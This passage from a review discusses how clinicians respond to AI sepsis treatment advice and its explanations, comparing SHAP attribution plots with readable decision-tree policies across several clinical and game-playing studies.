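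Unsafe advice had a strong influence in one case, but the shift was not apparent among physicians who had not asked for help. In a real hospital, senior colleagues might have corrected some of the altered doses. Among the 19 physicians with gaze data, the final vasopressor dose differed on average by 0.30 from unsafe advice and by 0.04 from safe advice. For fluid, the differences were similar, at 155 ml/h for unsafe advice and 171 ml/h for safe advice.

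### What the physicians looked at

The eye-tracking glasses counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The screen with the advice and explanations received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the difference almost entirely to the recommendation itself. The explanations averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, not a significant difference. If these are averages per explanation, the four together account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations, so the explanations may have attracted a little more attention too, but the sample was too small to tell.

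Physicians did not look significantly more at the chart or the monitor after unsafe advice either. They had already examined the patient, though, and may have remembered enough to judge the dose.

The physicians gave the explanations an average usefulness rating of 3.2 out of 4, but the ratings did not correlate with the number of eye fixations for any of the four types. Past cases had the lowest rating, 1.4, yet they received the most gaze of the four relative to the space they took up, about six times what chance would predict. The ranking of inputs received about three times the chance level. Past cases contain more text and take longer to read, so a long look does not show that a physician found an explanation useful.

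The researchers wanted to find out whether explanations help physicians reject unsafe advice, but this is difficult to determine because no physician saw the advice without explanations. They also gave the safe and unsafe versions of each case identical explanations, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Even close study of all four explanations could not have shown physicians which dose was dangerous. Physicians may also have recognised the extreme doses from general medical knowledge. The 83% therefore measures how well physicians detect gross errors, and the contribution of the explanations remains unknown.

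### Weak advice in difficult cases

Real policies are more likely to make moderate errors. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied how 228 US critical-care physicians used AI treatment advice in six complicated sepsis cases. The model, trained on the records of 21,065 patients, compares a patient with similar past patients, estimates mortality under 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, and recommends the one with the lowest estimate.

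Across 6,928 other patients, the model had scored higher than the clinicians under weighted importance sampling. The advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal values in several organ systems and in those whose viable treatments varied widely, which are cases where clinicians might most want help.

The experiment compared three formats of advice and did not test attribution plots. Each physician received one format and also decided one case without advice. A panel of five sepsis experts had scored every possible treatment in advance, so the researchers could measure the quality of each decision.

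| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation made significantly better decisions than those given a list of options to avoid. No format differed significantly from having no advice, although the difference for the single recommendation was close to significant.

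Physicians did far better with the single recommendation than they would have by always following it. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they saw no advice, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. When the advice was poor, however, they also tended to choose a treatment one step away from it on the grid of fluid and vasopressor levels, and these choices were optimal much more often than choices further away. This resembles the negotiation in the 2023 interviews, and the results are evidence that it can lead to better treatment.

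Seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and five of the seven had received the single recommendation. A recommendation can therefore prompt reflection without any explanation. To show that a SHAP plot improves decisions, researchers would have to compare a recommendation shown with the plot to the same recommendation shown alone. A comparison with unaided clinicians would not separate the effect of the plot from the effect of the advice.

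### Understanding and liking SHAP values

In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) tested interventional SHAP values as explanations for a learned prediction model that helps diagnose sepsis rather than choose treatment. Their 30 participants, half of them nurses, each completed eight assessments based on real patients' data.

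The participants interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%). In all 240, they reported that the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm had produced its result. All 30 participants preferred the display with SHAP values. The study did not measure whether they made better decisions or noticed wrong results.

The comprehension score is impressive and shows that busy clinicians can understand SHAP values. But each person answered eight times, so all five errors could have come from a single clinician who misread most of her plots. Unanimous approval is also easier to get when the alternative is a display with no explanation, since few people would ask for less information. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues describe the development of the Sepsis ImmunoScore in *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, and several of them also took part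 in the SHAP study. A replication by an independent team would be useful.

Applying these results to treatment advice is an inference. A diagnostic tool gives one result, and a positive bar means that an input raised it. With a treatment policy, the meaning of a bar depends on which output the plot explains. A clinician could correctly read the bar for age in a Q-value plot but still mistake it for a reason against treatment. A treatment policy also gives new advice every few hours, and each recommendation depends partly on earlier treatment.

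To test whether clinicians understand a SHAP plot of a treatment policy, researchers would need to ask harder questions than which input has the longest bar. They could ask whether the recommended dose would fall if the patient's lactate were normal, or whether a negative bar for age means the drug works less well in older people. The correct answer to both questions may be that the plot does not show this.

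In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman (2026) also studied a prediction tool, interviewing seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units. The tool was trained on hospital records to warn of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For each of two patients, participants saw the three main factors behind the alert according to each of two explanation methods, which did not fully agree. The figures label the methods only as Method 1 and Method 2, so the results cannot be attributed to SHAP in particular.

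The interviews covered acceptance of the explanations in detail but did not include a scored test of comprehension. Participants valued explanations that were clear, plausible and useful for deciding what to do next. The disagreement between the methods did not trouble them much, provided the alert itself was right. Six of the 14 said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

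That tolerance makes sense for an alert, because clinicians usually respond by examining the patient, whatever factors are listed. It may not extend to a recommended dose, because the clinician acts on the number itself. One senior doctor would let such a tool list the patients to see first, but added, "I do not trust it to tell me what dose of drug to use".

### Explanations that match a clinician's own reasoning

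Twelve of Rahman's 14 participants said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking. One preferred an explanation because it "fits with my ground truth". Agreement is a reasonable basis for trusting a colleague, whose reasons usually reflect training and experience that the clinician shares, but a familiar list of inputs is a much weaker basis for trusting a learned policy.

Suppose 70 of a policy's 100 recommendations are good, and clinicians find the explanation sensible for 90% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. This could easily happen in sepsis, where blood pressure and lactate are likely to appear in most plots whether or not the dose is right.

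| | Good advice | Bad advice | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible explanation | 63 | 24 | 72% |
| Strange explanation | 7 | 6 | 54% |

A sensible explanation raises the probability that the advice is good only from 70% to 72%. If sensible explanations were equally common for good and bad advice, the probability would stay at 70%. Yet clinicians may feel much more confident because the explanation matches what they already believe about sepsis.

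The choice of explanation method can also make explanations look more familiar to clinicians. Sivaraman and colleagues compared several ways of explaining the AI Clinician's groups and noted that SHAP with their tree-based classifier gave the most concise and clinically sensible results. They warn that the choice of technique can strongly affect what people conclude. If a team tries several methods and shows clinicians the one that looks most sensible, the explanations will resemble clinical reasoning partly because the team chose them that way.

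Experiments in other fields suggest that an explanation can persuade people merely by being there. In their eye-tracking article, Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment in which advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, whether good or poor. They also cite a study of antidepressant choice in which explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations.

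Clinicians who judge advice by its familiarity can also reject good advice. A learned policy is most valuable when it is based on a pattern they have missed, but an accurate explanation of that pattern may look wrong to them. Nagendran and colleagues raised this problem after the comments about implausible inputs in their 2023 experiment. If clinicians accept only advice they would have thought of themselves, the policy can do little to improve their current practice.

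### The case for showing explanations

The same invented numbers also support using explanations. A strange explanation lowers the probability that the advice is good from 70% to 54%, a much larger change than a sensible one produces. It is therefore a good reason to look at the advice again, though it doesn't prove an error.

Twelve of Rahman's participants said they would use explanations as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. A senior doctor said, "If it's a plausible explanation, then obviously I would have to rethink". Half of the group thought explanations could help when there was too much information to take in, or could prompt a safety check.

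Participants also welcomed explanations more in complex or unfamiliar situations than in routine ones. They expected junior staff to benefit most, because junior staff are still learning which measurements matter. Experienced clinicians would mainly want an explanation when the output differed from what they expected. Rahman concludes that explanations help establish trust in a new tool and matter less once users know how well it performs.

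An explanation is probably most useful when a clinician has information that the policy lacks. Suppose a policy recommends a large increase in vasopressor, and the SHAP plot attributes most of it to a mean arterial pressure of 45. The physician at the bedside sees that the pressure sensor is mounted too high, which makes the reading falsely low, and a cuff reads 70. The plot gives her a specific reason to reject the dose, when she might otherwise have wondered whether the recommendation reflected something she had missed. She needs to assume only that the policy relied heavily on a number she knows is wrong, not that the plot shows a causal effect of treatment.

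Clinicians need explanations in unfamiliar cases, but these are also the cases in which they are least able to spot a bad reason. In the 2026 sepsis experiment, the learned model performed worst in complex cases. A junior doctor may therefore find an explanation most convincing when the advice is least reliable. Access to a senior colleague would be a sensible safeguard, and junior physicians in the simulation often asked for one.

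### Testing whether SHAP helps clinicians reject bad advice

None of these studies measured how often clinicians rejected a real policy's bad advice with and without a SHAP plot of the recommended dose. Nagendran and colleagues suggest a design with six groups, in which safe or unsafe advice comes with a good explanation, a poor one or none. For a SHAP study, the good explanation could be the policy's actual plot and the poor one could be a plot from another patient. If clinicians responded the same way to both, the plot's content would not be helping them.

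The researchers would also have to measure how much safe advice clinicians reject. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are unsafe, and a plot raises the rejection rate from 83% to 92% for unsafe advice and from 29% to 45% for safe advice. Clinicians would then reject about one more unsafe recommendation and about 14 more safe ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the unsafe recommendations are and how good the clinicians' own alternatives are.

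Such a study would have to be much larger than the simulation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 83% to 92%, it would need about 210 responses to unsafe recommendations with a plot and 210 without, and more if each physician gave several responses. The 38 physicians in the simulation gave 76 responses in total. Larger studies are feasible with online cases, and the 2026 experiment had 228 participants. However, online cases leave out the patient, the nurse and the time pressure of a real ward.

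## Readable policies as an alternative to attribution plots

A clinician who doubts a recommendation could ask for the rule behind it instead of a plot of its inputs. Saulières divides readable policies into surrogates and policies that are readable from the start. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a treatment, can be either.

### A small tree for starting a vasopressor

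Take an invented tree that uses mean arterial pressure and lactate to decide whether to start a vasopressor:

- If the pressure is 65 mmHg or higher, wait.
- If it is below 55, start.
- If it is from 55 to 64, start if lactate is above 2 mmol/l and otherwise wait.

Suppose pressure is 65 or higher in half of all decisions, 55 to 64 in 30% and below 55 in 20%, and lactate is above 2 in half of each group. With marginal replacement and all these decisions as the reference, a bar chart would show a global importance of 0.36 for pressure and 0.15 for lactate. A clinician would learn from the chart that the policy depends more on pressure than on lactate.

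The tree gives her much more to check. She might object that its threshold of 65 is too low for a patient with long-standing high blood pressure. The tree also shows that lactate matters only when pressure is from 55 to 64. A pressure below 55 is enough to start the drug even if lactate is normal. She can also work out what would change the advice. A patient with a pressure of 60 and a lactate of 3 would no longer qualify for the drug if the pressure rose to 65 or the lactate fell to 2.

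A waterfall plot for one patient would not replace the tree, which shows that lactate has no effect on the recommendation at a pressure of 50. For a patient with that pressure and a normal lactate, the plot would still show −0.075 for lactate, along with +0.725 for pressure.

Omissions are also easier to notice in a tree. This tree has no split on whether the patient has received fluid, which clinicians usually give first. If fluid were missing from a bar chart, the reader might assume that it ranked just below the top ten.

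The example favours trees because it has two inputs and one yes-or-no decision. A sepsis policy may have 47 inputs and 25 treatments.

### Sepsis networks distilled into trees

Distillation means training a simple model to reproduce the output of a complicated one. *From Black Box to Bedside* (Lan, Yu and Charles, 2025) applies it to sepsis policies in two phases.

In the first phase, they trained deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate Q-values, on intensive-care records from MIMIC-III. They also tried combining several networks and using behaviour-cloning regularisation. Behaviour cloning means learning to predict what clinicians did, and using it as a regulariser pulls the network towards the recorded treatments, much as the penalty in conservative Q-learning does.

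Agreement with clinicians rose from 0.231 for the baseline network to 0.906 for the regularised one, and the estimated value of the policy did not fall. This gain comes entirely from the network, because the trees are introduced only in the second phase.

A policy is easier to evaluate when it agrees with clinicians more often. Suppose a stay has 13 decisions and each matches the clinicians' choice independently of the others. At an agreement of 0.906, all 13 decisions would match for about 28% of patients, who would keep some weight in importance sampling. At 0.231, practically none would. However, a policy that makes the same choice as clinicians nine times out of ten has less room to improve on them.

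In the second phase, Lan and colleagues distilled the policies into shallow trees in three ways, which they call greedy, probabilistic and Q-regression. To see what these terms usually mean, suppose the network's Q-values are 35 for a low dose, 34 for a medium dose and 10 for no drug.

- A greedy tree learns only that the network chose the low dose.
- A probabilistic tree learns probabilities derived from the Q-values, such as 73% for the low dose and 27% for the medium one.
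- A Q-regression tree learns to predict the three Q-values and then recommends the treatment with the highest.

The probabilistic and Q-regression trees have the advantage of learning that giving a medium dose would be a small error and giving no drug a serious one.

Lan and colleagues report a fidelity of at least 0.998 for the trees, so a tree would differ from the regularised network in at most two of 1,000 decisions. The network would differ from clinicians in 94 of them, and the tree would reproduce at least 92 of those disagreements. That makes the tree a far better guide to the disagreements than a surrogate whose errors are just as common, which is a danger in the dexmedetomidine charts.

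Such high fidelity also suggests that the network's policy was simple. A tree with four levels of questions has at most 16 end points, so it can recommend at most 16 of the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. If a tree of that size reproduced nearly every decision, the network must rarely have recommended the other nine. For example, it may have learned mostly to continue the current treatment. A printed tree would make this obvious, because its first question would be about the previous dose. Neither the agreement nor the fidelity measures whether patients would do better.

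### SILVER and ReShap: readable rules for games

Two related methods combine Shapley values with readable models, but researchers have tested them only in games and simple control tasks. The results show how distillation can succeed or fail, but they are not evidence about treating patients.

Li, Siddique and Cao introduced SILVER in 2025 for tasks with two actions, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Qian and Zhao extended it to two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man with 9 actions and RoadRunner with 18. A neural network first condenses the screen into 16 numbers, which serve as the inputs. The extended method then has five steps:

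1. Run the trained policy for 1,000 games and calculate the 16 SHAP values for each sampled state.
2. Sort the states by their SHAP values into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, find a state whose SHAP values are about equally far from both centres. This gives 36 boundary states for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for RoadRunner.
4. Ask the original policy which action it takes in each boundary state.
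5. Fit a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to these states and actions.

The fourth step is the main change. The original SILVER inferred the action from the nearest clusters, which becomes ambiguous with many actions.

Boundary states are a sensible place to look for thresholds, but 36 of them amount to only four per action, and the readable model is fitted without any ordinary, clear-cut states. The policy is also not necessarily undecided in a state halfway between two clusters of SHAP values. For policies that always output a single action, Qian and Zhao's formula averages action codes, which has no clear meaning when the actions are nine separate choices.

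The logistic regression for one Ms. Pac-Man policy chose the same action as the original policy in 82.9% of states but scored poorly. A tree for a RoadRunner policy matched the original's action in only 54.7% of states but scored slightly higher than the original. Trees generally earned the most reward and linear regressions the least.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, dropped the boundary states. They ran each policy, recorded every state it visited and the action it took, and fitted the same three kinds of model to the full set. They still calculated SHAP values to describe the policy, but did not use them to choose the training states. Besides the two Atari games, they tested LunarLander, in which the policy fires engines to land a spacecraft. These are the returns of the readable models as a percentage of the original policy's return:

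| Game and learning algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1471.0 |

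The table omits A2C in the Atari games because those policies took the same action in every state, so a tree with a single leaf reproduced them perfectly. The linear regressions did badly because they predict one number and round it to the nearest action code.

Fidelity and return can diverge, most clearly in LunarLander. The tree for the DQN policy matched it in 78.0% of states and kept less than half of its return, while the logistic regression matched it in 73.0% and nearly doubled its return. A wrong action does little harm in some states and causes a crash in others, but fidelity counts each as one error. To account for this, *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) fits a softmax regression, a readable model that gives each action a probability, and weights the actions by their advantage, meaning how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average in that state. Training a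 sepsis tree this way would put more weight on reproducing a life-saving dose than on reproducing a choice between two nearly equal ones.

The printed ReShap trees have at most three levels of questions, but the scores in the table come from the full trees. A reader can therefore follow a printed tree without knowing how well it performs.

The comprehension test has a similar problem. Fifty participants worked out the tree's action in four Ms. Pac-Man states. The values listed for these states omit input 13, which the ReShap tree checks first, but they fit the conditions in the earlier SILVER tree. The participants may therefore have been reading the older tree. The Atari inputs also have no names, so participants could follow the arithmetic but not judge whether the rule made sense. LunarLander's inputs are physical quantities such as falling speed, which are closer to the inputs of a clinical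 policy.

### Describing a policy or replacing it

The RoadRunner tree has 54.7% fidelity, so it fails as an explanation because it chooses a different action from the network almost half the time. However, it plays slightly better than the network. Whether fidelity or performance matters more depends on whether the network or the tree makes the decisions.

If the network still recommends treatments and the tree only describes it, any difference between them can mislead a clinician into approving a rule that the network does not follow. If the hospital deploys the tree as the policy, this problem disappears, because the rule she reads produces the recommendation. The deployed tree then needs its own evaluation, since the network's estimated return is weak evidence about a tree that behaves differently. It must also be the tree that clinicians inspected, not a longer version. The hospital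 could use a simulator to help check it, as Gross did for a network with COOL-MC.

In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025) fitted trees to clinicians' decisions in rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis and turned the trees into policies, without using a neural network. Suppose clinicians chose treatment A for 60% of the similar patients at one end point of a tree, B for 30% and C for 10%. The simplest policy always recommends A. A less restrictive one offers A and B, with probabilities of 67% and 33% as guidance, and leaves the choice to the clinician. A third recommends whichever of A and B had the better average outcome among these patients.

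Offering more treatments raises the effective sample size but gives clinicians less advice. Choosing by average outcome is riskier, because unrecorded differences between patients may confound the comparison.

When an ordinary decision tree was fitted to the arthritis data, most of its upper splits were on the previous drug, and the same later splits were repeated under each drug. Matsson and colleagues therefore used one tree to predict whether the patient would switch drugs and another to predict the new drug. A clinician can then read the reasons for switching separately from the reasons for choosing a particular replacement.

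On average, the resulting policies had higher estimated values than current practice in both diseases, whereas the estimates for policies from offline reinforcement learning varied too much to be very useful. Matsson and colleagues do not guarantee that their policies are better. The tree may also describe clinicians inaccurately, but since it is the policy itself, it cannot misrepresent the policy.

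### Decisions on which clinicians differ

In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied 15,653 intensive-care stays in which patients had low blood pressure. They used reinforcement learning only where clinicians had treated similar patients differently. The policy chooses no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both.

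The researchers began with 123 inputs and used a random forest to find the 20 that best predicted treatment. They added others that clinicians considered important and trained a model to measure how similar two patients were. For each hour with a mean arterial pressure below 65, they looked for very similar patient-hours. If at least two treatments were each common among them, they called that hour a decision point. They grouped these points into 19 decision regions.

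They kept splitting regions that patients too often left and soon re-entered. Such loops could have let the policy earn reward by keeping a patient in the same region indefinitely.

The policy recommends one of the four options in each region. Outside the regions it follows usual practice, and clinicians always choose the drug and the dose. These restrictions keep the policy close to what clinicians already do. Its effective sample size was between 705 and 785, depending on the reward, compared with 1,000 for current practice. The dexmedetomidine policy in Seoul had an effective sample size of 3.33.

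The estimated scores were also higher than those for current practice (−0.30 against −0.67 for the version that rewarded survival). The negative scores are puzzling because rewards of 1 for survival and 0 for death cannot have a negative average. Zhang and colleagues warn that a promising estimate does not show that a policy is effective or safe.

With only 19 regions, one figure could show the recommendations under all three rewards next to clinicians' choices. In response to several rounds of feedback from collaborating clinicians, the researchers added inputs and concentrated on pressures below 65. They then examined the regions with high mortality, using charts of average measurements and of what tended to happen after each treatment.

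In region 2, blood pressure was only slightly low, and lactate and urine output were not worrying. Clinicians tended to give vasopressors, but two of the three policies recommended no treatment. The third, which was rewarded for raising blood pressure, did recommend treatment, so a reader can see how the choice of reward changed the advice.

In regions 6 and 7, the policies tended to recommend both fluids and vasopressors, although patients had already received high doses. Patients in region 6 also needed a lot of oxygen, so clinicians may have held back fluid to protect their lungs. Zhang and colleagues flagged these recommendations for further investigation.

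Regions 17 and 18 contained the patients with the lowest pressures, and two of the policies recommended no treatment for them. This resembles the fault that Gottesman and colleagues found in sepsis policies, which withheld treatment from the sickest patients. Readers can see the pattern in the list of recommendations, but could easily have missed it in a bar chart. Zhang and colleagues suggest that treatment may have been futile in these cases, but confounding by severity is at least as plausible.

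The researchers also read the clinical notes for 50 patients whose treatment differed from the recommendation. The notes contained plans such as "trend serum lactate" but no reasons for particular treatments. The researchers could therefore identify questionable advice, but they usually couldn't tell whether the clinician or the policy was right. They also did the review themselves rather than through a scored test by an independent panel.

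A decision region is less precise than a branch of a decision tree. A computer assigns patients to regions by a learned measure of similarity, and a clinician who sees only a region's average values cannot always tell which patients belong to it. Zhang and colleagues hope that validated recommendations could become guidelines that clinicians can use at the bedside without a computer, but someone would first have to turn the regions into explicit thresholds.

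### What a short rule can cost

A tree with three levels of questions can give at most eight different recommendations, so it cannot cover all 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Adding levels would allow more combinations but make the tree harder to read. A small difference in a measurement can also reverse the advice if it crosses a threshold. At a pressure of 60, the vasopressor tree recommends waiting if lactate is 2.0 and starting the drug if it is 2.1, although the laboratory might not reliably distinguish the two values.

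Small changes in the training data can change the tree's questions. Suppose the SOFA score is almost as good as blood pressure at separating patients who start the drug from those who wait. Replacing a few patients in the training data could then move the score to the top of the tree, and the software would choose all the later questions for different groups of patients. The old and new trees might agree on nearly every recommendation but give clinicians different reasons for them. Refitting the tree to resampled patients would show how often the first few questions stay the same.

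A tree trained to imitate a network is most likely to miss rare exceptions. Suppose the network starts vasopressin in severe shock unless clinicians suspect gut ischaemia, and this exception determines 2 of every 1,000 decisions. A tree that omitted the exception could still agree with the network on 99.8% of decisions, a fidelity of 0.998. Only 20 of 10,000 records would involve the exception, so if the software required at least 50 records in each leaf, these records could not have a separate leaf. If this tree replaced the network, the explanation would match the policy, but patients in severe shock with suspected gut ischaemia would get vasopressin.

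Finally, a rule can be easy to read and still be wrong. Most clinicians would notice the error in a tree that withheld vasopressors whenever the SOFA score was above 15. They would be less likely to question "start if lactate is above 2", because it sounds like a guideline. But the policy might have learned that threshold from patients whose lactate was about to fall anyway, and clinicians couldn't tell this from the tree.
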